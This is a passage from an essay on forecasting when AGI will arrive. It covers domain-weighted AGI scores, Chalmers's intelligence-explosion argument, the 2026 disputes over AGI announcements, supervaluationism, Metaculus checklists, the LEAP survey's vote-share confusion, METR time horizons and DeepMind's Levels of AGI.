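GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so it would score higher under any positive weights for the ten domains. But its score of 57% depends heavily on the weights. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest, it would score 44%.

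Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other schemes could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, which would make it in effect an amnesiac. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points towards AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for an alternative to the simple average. One option is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would then score zero, because one of its ten scores is zero.

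These criticisms apply more to the score for partial progress than to the definition. AGI requires 100%, which under any positive weights means full marks in every domain. Exceptional ability in one domain can't make up for weakness in another, since even a system that proves new theorems gets at most ten points for mathematics. The equal weights therefore affect a chart of rising scores, but not the date on which a machine reaches AGI in this sense. Progress in the slowest domain is a better basis for forecasting that date than the total score.

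The date depends on which domains are on the list and how hard the tests are. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of sixteen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory to measure generality but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A disembodied system with full marks for everything else would score 50% on that measure but could still be AGI under the Hendrycks definition. The theory behind the tests doesn't settle which of the two is right.

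*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed independently of the dispute over AI, from later decisions about adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying the results. It credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking the ones a system is good at. A fixed list is better than arguing about "intelligence" with no list, because people can settle the question by agreeing on a threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a list of human abilities is too narrow and shouldn't be called general, but their objection concerns the name and the goal, and the comparison with people would still work.

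### Doing without intelligence

Chalmers asked whether the most important claims about machines surpassing people need the idea of intelligence at all. He was examining a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a still more intelligent one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

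Chalmers first states the argument with a single scale, as a simplifying assumption. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The second definition asks even more of the scale than the first, because it compares distances as well as ranks. He accepts that there may be no such scale and restates the argument without one. It then needs two capacities, which can be quite specific:

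1. People can create a system with more of some capacity *G* than they have themselves.
2. Increases in *G* bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with *G*.
3. Large enough increases in *G* bring increases in another capacity, *H*, that people care about.
4. So, unless something prevents it, *G* will grow far beyond human levels, and *H* will grow with it.

*G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. If each generation of systems is 10% better at programming than the one before, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as good as the people who started the process. This calculation doesn't require comparing programming with poetry or deciding whether the result is "more intelligent" than a person.

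The argument depends mostly on its second step, and Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to that step. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, with each gain half the last, progress levels off at about 21% above the starting point. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind Chalmers's argument and a similar one by Bostrom lack enough support. The second step also requires a meaningful unit, since "10% better at programming" has to mean 10% of something. The time taken to finish a fixed project might provide one, but different measures could give different growth rates.

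The third step brings back part of the original objection. Chalmers admits that abilities that are correlated in people might not be correlated in machines, so a huge increase in programming ability might not bring much skill at diplomacy. He answers that the link need not be direct, because a system that is very good at designing other systems could design one that is good at diplomacy. He calls the extent of such links a substantive open question.

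Chalmers's reply is the only one of these that answers the objection without an overall ranking, and so without choosing weights. It does this by changing the question. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it forecasts an automated coder before it forecasts AGI, and disputes over the coder's date can depend on measurements of programming. But forecasting superhuman programming is different from forecasting when machines will surpass human intelligence. In the same paper, Chalmers also wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. For that forecast he returned to the single scale, defining human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average human.

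## Does a blurred boundary make the date unanswerable?

In 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry announced that AGI had arrived, while others looked at the same systems and said it hadn't. Many of them disagreed more about what counts as AGI than about what the systems could do. The boundary of "AGI" is vague, so no evidence could fix an exact date, but evidence can still settle a good deal about when AGI arrives.

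### The announcements

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was praising a customer. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

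Huang didn't define AGI, and his earlier remarks don't use the term consistently. R&D World reports that he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant that an AI agent could create an app that briefly went viral and was worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* dates that claim to March and reports that on an earnings call in August he described the milestone as senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. By his March standard, AGI existed before Astra did, so Astra can't have been the first AGI.

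Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the launch briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman was more informative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That answer is more credible than Huang's single day because it gives a range and allows for people having different thresholds.

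Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the academic case in February, before Astra. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. According to excerpts in the reading notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they assume that humans have general intelligence and observe that it comes in degrees. If so, it would be unfair to require a machine to excel at everything, since no person does.

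Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them to do almost anything. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published an essay saying that AGI was already here.

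### What the two sides disagree about

Chalmers's test, which bans the disputed word and looks for whatever disagreement remains, gives different results for different pairs.

The disagreement between Huang and Marcus seems to be almost entirely about the threshold. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film. But three require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so a system that failed all three could do at most seven. Huang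 and Marcus could agree that Astra might produce a hit app but couldn't write a prize-winning novel, and still give opposite answers about whether it is AGI.

Marcus's dispute with Chen and colleagues is partly about facts. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, so high scores don't establish general intelligence. Researchers can test whether models do much worse on unfamiliar problems than on benchmarks, and if they do, people who rely on benchmarks have overestimated them. But Marcus also accuses his opponents of confusing "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself". If an approximation did as well as people on unfamiliar problems too, it's hard to see what further experiment would show whether it was intelligence itself.

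*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, finds a bigger problem in the question than in the argument. It notes that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though the two can differ. Many definitions of AGI require the ability to do most jobs, which a ten-year-old lacks despite having general intelligence by most people's standards.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, agreed with OpenAI about Astra's scores but not about what they meant. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, where it must work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on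 96% of levels. ARC Prize warned that a near-perfect score on its benchmark doesn't prove AGI, and according to The Next Web, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not yet sufficient.

The two scores also raise the question of what counts as part of the system. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that it didn't matter whether a system learns by changing its internal numbers or by writing notes to itself, as long as it adapts to what people need. Two people could know exactly how Astra works and still disagree about whether it learns, because only one of them counts the notes as part of the system.

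The AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running series of AGI conferences, declined to settle the matter. It says that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that neither Huang nor Brockman specified one, so it compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed. OpenAI reports uneven scores for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids, because OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced it. Running the missing tests would therefore reduce some of the uncertainty about Astra.

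The people who made "AGI" a research goal disagree mostly about what generality requires. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Nobody disputes that language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, so Bach and Agüera y Arcas differ over whether that matters. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and says it lacks a creative spark. He also says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. The second remark is no reason to deny that Astra is AGI, since most definitions require AGI only to match people.

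The argument moved on to superintelligence in November. On the 20th, an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, without naming the model he meant. Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The proof, even if correct, doesn't conflict with LeCun's point about cars. He and Musk are giving different weight to mathematics and driving.

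A clear definition doesn't always produce a clear answer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He then tried a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, on various hard projects. It designed a business that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had presented it, though he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business. It also wrote a 182-page research paper that had a clever design but wasn't publishable as it stood. His verdict on whether the model was AGI was "almost". More tests might sway him either way, but "most experts" and "most tasks" have no exact cutoffs, so he could still be unsure with all the results he wanted.

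### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared progress towards AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination's vagueness hardly matters from far away, because everyone agrees on the direction and the rough distance. People start to disagree about whether they have arrived only when they get close.

Suppose you set out for the Bay Area from Denver, about 1,250 miles away. By the official nine-county definition, you reach it about 70 miles before San Francisco. Someone who thinks it starts at the bay itself would say you have another 40 miles to go. That difference is only about 3% of the trip from Denver, but once you are in Vacaville, a town between the two points, it determines whether you have arrived.

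If AGI is like this, we should expect arguments like those of 2026 as AI gets close to it. Critics can instead conclude that the idea was never coherent and that nobody noticed until they had to apply it to a real machine. Siegler, for instance, thinks people could never have agreed on a definition and that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

Both sides would predict more disputes, so the increase doesn't favour either. Clear cases are a better test. If "AGI" is merely vague, people should still agree about systems far from the boundary. They do agree at the lower end, since nobody in these disputes would call a pocket calculator AGI. At the upper end, Huang, Chen, LeCun and Bach would presumably all accept a single system that could learn any job, including physical ones, as quickly as a person and do it better. But Agüera y Arcas says that some people now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine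 is conscious or has a soul, and no list of abilities would satisfy them. The idea still has clear cases for most of the people arguing, which counts against the claim that it is incoherent.

Another weakness of Irving's comparison is that the Bay Area is small compared with the drive from Denver. When Müller and Bostrom began their survey in 2012, Agüera y Arcas's date for AGI (2023 at the latest) was about 11 years away. The date LEAP's experts later gave for a much stricter definition, 2050, was 38 years away. The gap between the two dates was more than twice as long as the wait for the first. This is more like setting out from Chicago for "the West", which some people think begins at the Missouri River and others at the Rocky Mountains. Even in 2012, the vague boundary made a difference of decades, and one respondent thought machines might already have reached the target.

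### Every reasonable line

Philosophers have a standard way of handling claims like these, called *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine set out in 1975. You consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. If a claim is true on all of them, it is settled as true, and if it is false on all of them, it is settled as false. Otherwise it is unsettled, and learning more about the world won't settle it.

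The table applies it to five possible thresholds for AGI, using invented dates. Meeting any threshold means also meeting those listed above it.

| Threshold | Assumed date | "AGI by 2030" | "AGI in 2036" | "AGI by 2100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts almost any task that people can put into words | 2023 | True | False | True |
| Matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | 2028 | True | False | True |
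| Beats 90% of professionals in every office occupation | 2036 | False | True | True |
| Does every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people | 2055 | False | False | True |
| Does all that and learns new skills from as little practice as a person needs | 2070 | False | False | True |

"AGI by 2100" is true in every row, so it is settled even though the word "AGI" is vague, while "AGI by 2030" is unsettled because it is true in two rows and false in three. "In which year will AGI arrive?" has no settled answer, because no single year is right in more than one row. But "between 2023 and 2070" is right in every row, so an interval may be an honest answer even from someone who knows all five dates. The width of that interval comes from the vagueness of "AGI", not from ignorance of what machines will do.

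Whether a claim such as "AGI by 2100" is settled depends on which thresholds count as reasonable. If someone adds a sixth threshold that requires consciousness, the claim is no longer settled, because machines might never meet that threshold. It seems fair to leave out Huang's billion-dollar app, since one lucky hit is weak evidence of general ability. But no sharp rule separates reasonable thresholds from unreasonable ones, so the ends of the interval are blurred too.

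The theory also has the odd consequence that "There is some year in which AGI arrives" is true in every row, even though no particular year is settled as the year it arrives. Timothy Williamson, who finds this kind of result unacceptable, argued in 1994 that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If he is right, AGI arrives in a definite year, but even someone who knew everything about the machines couldn't tell which. Forecasters don't have to choose between these theories, because under either one, no evidence will ever identify the year.

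Real forecasters don't know the dates in the table, so they need a probability for each threshold. One might give a 99% chance that machines will meet the easiest threshold by 2040 and a 10% chance that they will meet the hardest. The chance of "AGI by 2040" is then anywhere from 10% to 99%, depending on the threshold. For 2100, the same forecaster might say 99% and 75%, a much narrower range. This illustrates Irving's point that the choice of threshold matters less when the deadline is distant enough.

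Better evidence would change the probability for each threshold, but people would still have to choose which threshold to use. Even if they agreed on one, their forecasts could differ. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend largely on people's views of how technology develops over the long term, such as whether rapid growth continues or levels off. So two people who both mean the third threshold could still put it twenty years apart.

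The same table shows how Huang's 2026 and LEAP's 2050 could both be right. Huang may have had something like the second threshold in mind, and LEAP's question is close to the third. But Huang never said what he meant, so nobody can check.

### Thresholds that move after someone meets them

The word "AGI" could also change its meaning as machines improve. Peter Gacs was describing this kind of change when he predicted that people would never have to acknowledge the machines' victory. An anonymous respondent in the PT-AI comments quoted his prediction and gave the example of Michael Dyer, who had taken part in the same discussion as Gacs. Dyer had dismissed the 2011 win by IBM's program Watson over Ken Jennings, a champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. "The goalpost can always be moved," the respondent wrote, and expected that it would be.

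People have certainly moved the boundary. Musser writes that the field redrew it after programs beat people at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots, so that machines stayed on the other side. Chen and colleagues criticize this kind of change, describing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as dogma in a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*

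But some revisions are justified because the old test measured the wrong thing. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion just by searching enormous numbers of positions. Hofstadter's guess was wrong, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Dismissing Watson's win also looks more reasonable in hindsight, because IBM spent years trying to adapt the system to medicine, with disappointing results.

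A harder test is a good correction if whoever proposes it explains what the old test was supposed to indicate and points to a system that passed without having it. Proposing one without an explanation is merely retreating. Timing is also useful evidence, because a standard published before a result can't be a reaction to it.

Marcus does fairly well by these criteria, though Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts. He helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop their definition of AGI, but after Astra came out he turned to the ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. He had published both standards before Astra existed, but he chose between them afterwards, and the one he chose demands at least one prize-calibre achievement. The other standard isn't obviously easier, however, since it requires full marks even on memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

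People can also lower the threshold for AGI, which Gacs's prediction leaves out. Marcus complains that people have redefined AGI as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work, or as high scores on standard benchmarks, and that both changes drop the generality in the original idea. Musser says that AI companies, having pursued AGI, are now trying to erase the distinction between machine and human that the field used to defend. By 2026 some of the most powerful people in the industry were eager to announce AGI, though Gacs had expected people to be reluctant to concede defeat. Companies that sell chips and models benefit from such announcements.

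Moving the threshold changes what people will mean by "AGI", but it doesn't change what earlier forecasters predicted. Anyone who checks Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 when that year comes should use their wording about most human professions, even if everyone has adopted Marcus's or Huang's standard by then.

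## Can the question be repaired, or should it be replaced?

People who find "When will AGI arrive?" too vague have tried to repair it. Some replace "AGI" with a list of tests, some appoint a judge to decide whether AGI exists, and others ask about something narrower and measurable. These changes make a forecast easier to check, but the new question may not be the one people cared about. A few critics think everyone should stop asking for a date.

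### A list of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus uses a checklist. In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in a typed conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas.
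- Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what appears on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't join four separate programs together. For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game. Metaculus first called such a system an AGI and now calls it "weakly general".

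A second question asks about the first "general" AI system and sets harder tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, describes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic skills and high scores on MMLU and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

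In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. The first range could begin in the past because the question counts the day someone first publicly describes the system, even if the judges rule on it much later. Forecasters were therefore giving about a 25% chance that a system meeting all four conditions was already public but unconfirmed.

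The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved a great deal. The Decoder reports that it went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It has since moved later. In August 2025 the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027, and by June 2026 it was June 2028. The date moved 14 months later in about ten months, even though most forecasters were underestimating AI progress at the time. One likely reason is that a checklist depends on somebody running the tests, so the median is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run them. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, and AI companies have little to gain from proving that a model can explore a game from the 1980s.

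People also disagree about which conditions AI has met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that only the video game was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But those are three models, and the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-3's developers also reported a score of about 78% on Winogrande, the set of schemas that Metaculus gives as an example, which is too low to meet that condition, so a later model would have to meet it. AI companies don't publish all their training data, so outsiders can't check how many SAT exams a model has seen.

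The Turing test is just as disputed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which a person tries to make the system fail. The interrogators GPT-4.5 fooled had five minutes and mostly made small talk. An experienced judge could ask for something the model's developer has forbidden and see whether the model refuses in a way no person would. If the dispute continues, the question's author and two AI experts he picks will settle it by majority vote.

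A system could also meet every condition without being what most people mean by AGI. Because the tests are public, a company could train a model on the four tasks and still have one that is very bad at accounting. Any short list of public tests has this problem. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that satisfies the harder checklist won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI, though they had staked so little that the figure is weak evidence.

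### A judge

A question can instead name a person or panel to decide whether AGI has arrived, which forecasters call *intersubjective resolution*. A judge can take account of things the question's author didn't foresee, such as a model that passes every exam but doesn't retain what its user said last week. But forecasters then have to predict both what machines will be able to do and what the judge will think of it.

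The 2022 persuasion tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those two probabilities reaches 50% in about 2077. The tournament also asked for the date of "advanced AI", defined by a checklist much like Metaculus's, and the superforecasters' median was 2060. Domain experts gave 2046 for the checklist, and a straight line between their Bostrom probabilities reaches 50% in about 2055, though only five of them answered that question. Both groups seem to have thought Bostrom would be harder to satisfy than the checklist.

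Relying on a single judge is also risky. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for who replaces him. He might also change his standard. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what machines will be able to do in 2050 could get the answer wrong by failing to predict how he would rule.

A panel depends less on one person's views, but someone has to choose the panel. One market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, would pay out if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. A trader refused to bet on those terms, arguing that such experts are biased. LEAP's broader panel reduces that problem, but each panelist is predicting a vote they may take part in.

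Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but a company could pass it by selling a popular product that was nothing like AGI.

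In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Such a panel faces pressure that Bostrom doesn't, because its verdict would move billions of dollars from one company to the other. In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition on OpenAI's payments with a fixed end date of 2030.

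### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, led to a dispute that shows how easily a question about judges can go wrong. The survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and it can make three-minute songs that listeners in a blind test would rate as highly as a major label's. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

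In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey's slow scenario already described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents had no scenario in which AI barely improved. Bouchard worried that they would anchor on the slow scenario, treating it as a natural minimum and adjusting their expectations upwards. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard suggested that the lowest scenario should be one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

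One LEAP author replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. Adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some respondents had even said that the slow scenario had already happened, which another commenter found hard to believe. Sceptics could therefore answer the question, but the scenarios may still have affected their answers. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give some people a version whose slowest scenario described less progress. The LEAP author said that the project was testing framing, and agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching".

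Bouchard raised a more serious problem a few days later. The institute had reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, and their answers are expected vote shares, not probabilities. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

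To see the difference, suppose a panelist has a view on how likely rapid progress is and on how colleagues would vote in each case:

> expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

The table shows three invented panelists.

| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress | Share who choose "rapid" if it is | Share who choose "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
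| A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

All three should answer 23%, even though C thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as A does. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the whole panel would vote the same way and be right.

The answers also depend on how respondents summarise their uncertainty. LEAP's scoring penalises squared errors, so the best answer is the expected share, but a respondent who didn't work this out might give the most likely share instead. A would then answer 20%, B 10% and C 5%, so C would give the lowest figure despite being the panelist who thought rapid progress most likely.

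The blogger titotal analyzed this problem in detail and raised it with the institute. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. Titotal acknowledged that the mistake affected only one of the report's 18 questions.

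The institute asked about votes because it wants to know who forecasts well, and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast. Titotal's solution was to ask first for the chance that progress will be rapid, then for the chance that most of the panel will say so. The first answer gives the respondent's opinion, and the second can be scored.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over shares because it asks for the *probability* that more than half of the panelists will agree. But the panel can still be wrong. A forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050, and give the panel an 80% chance of recognising it if it has arrived and a 5% chance of announcing it if it hasn't. That forecaster should answer 50%, and a reader who took this as their probability of AGI would be ten percentage points too low.

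### Something narrower

Forecasters can also give up on AGI and predict something they can measure. METR's time horizon is the most widely used substitute. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

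Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *h* is 15 hours and *b* is 0.86. The system will then complete 80% of three-hour tasks, about 63% of eight-hour tasks, half of 15-hour tasks and 20% of 75-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon of three hours is almost the same as the 3 hours and 6 minutes that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured for a real model in May 2026. If the real model's curve has a similar shape, AI may already have reached the programming part of LEAP's slow scenario, at least on tasks as tidy as METR's.

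Forecasters can check their predictions of time horizons within months and learn from their errors. But METR needs tasks that are hard enough to make systems fail, and these are slow and expensive to produce because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one to time it. The larger problem is that a system that can complete month-long programming tasks might still be bad at messier work, such as running a café. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists this gap between clean tests and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI run simulated vending machines and a real café, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

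The AI Futures Project's automated coder is less like a benchmark and closer to what people care about, because a company whose AI writes all its code might improve that AI much faster. But somebody may still have to judge whether an automated coder has arrived, as with AGI.

Economic growth seems clearly measurable and obviously important. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament were asked whether world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in any year before 2100. Using the previous peak is sensible because it avoids counting a mere recovery as growth. If a war cut output from 100 to 80 and it recovered to 95 the next year, output would have grown almost 19% that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

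Superforecasters answered this question very differently from the one about AGI. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave explosive growth a 2.75% chance by 2100, but gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then. After the tournament, superforecasters also gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world just as profoundly. The growth forecast alone would suggest that they had almost ruled AGI out. They apparently expected that a machine Bostrom would call AGI would leave the economy growing at near its usual pace, or at least take a long time to change it.

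Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the word "AGI" but divided it into grades. Their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* rates a system by how well it performs and how general it is. A chess program can be far above any human and still be narrow, so it gets a high grade for performance but doesn't count as any level of AGI. For general systems, the levels are:

| Level | Performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
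|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar chatbots of 2023 at level 1 and said that no system had reached level 2. On this scale, Agüera y Arcas's 2023 and LEAP's 2050 are dates for different levels, roughly 1 and 3. Each level is still vague, though, and the paper doesn't give a fixed list of tasks. Five vague levels are more informative than one vague threshold, but a dispute over whether a system is at level 2 or level 3 could go much like those over Astra.

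### What a clear answer is worth

A measurable question is useful only if its answer changes what we expect about the things that matter. Suppose you want to know whether AI will put a tenth of office workers out of a job by 2035, and you have a good forecast of whether AI will reach a one-month time horizon, as measured by METR, by 2030. If you think mass job losses have a 30% chance if AI reaches that horizon and a 5% chance if it doesn't, learning whether it does would be very useful. If your two figures were 16% and 14%, you would learn almost nothing about job losses, however precise METR's measurement was. Forecasters seldom publish these conditional figures, so readers have to guess how much a benchmark matters.

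The opposite approach is to ask about the thing people care about without defining it. Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes the State of AI Report each autumn with predictions for the following year. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, he writes that he and his colleagues grade their predictions each year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Eight of the nine new predictions describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents, but the ninth is only the phrase "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

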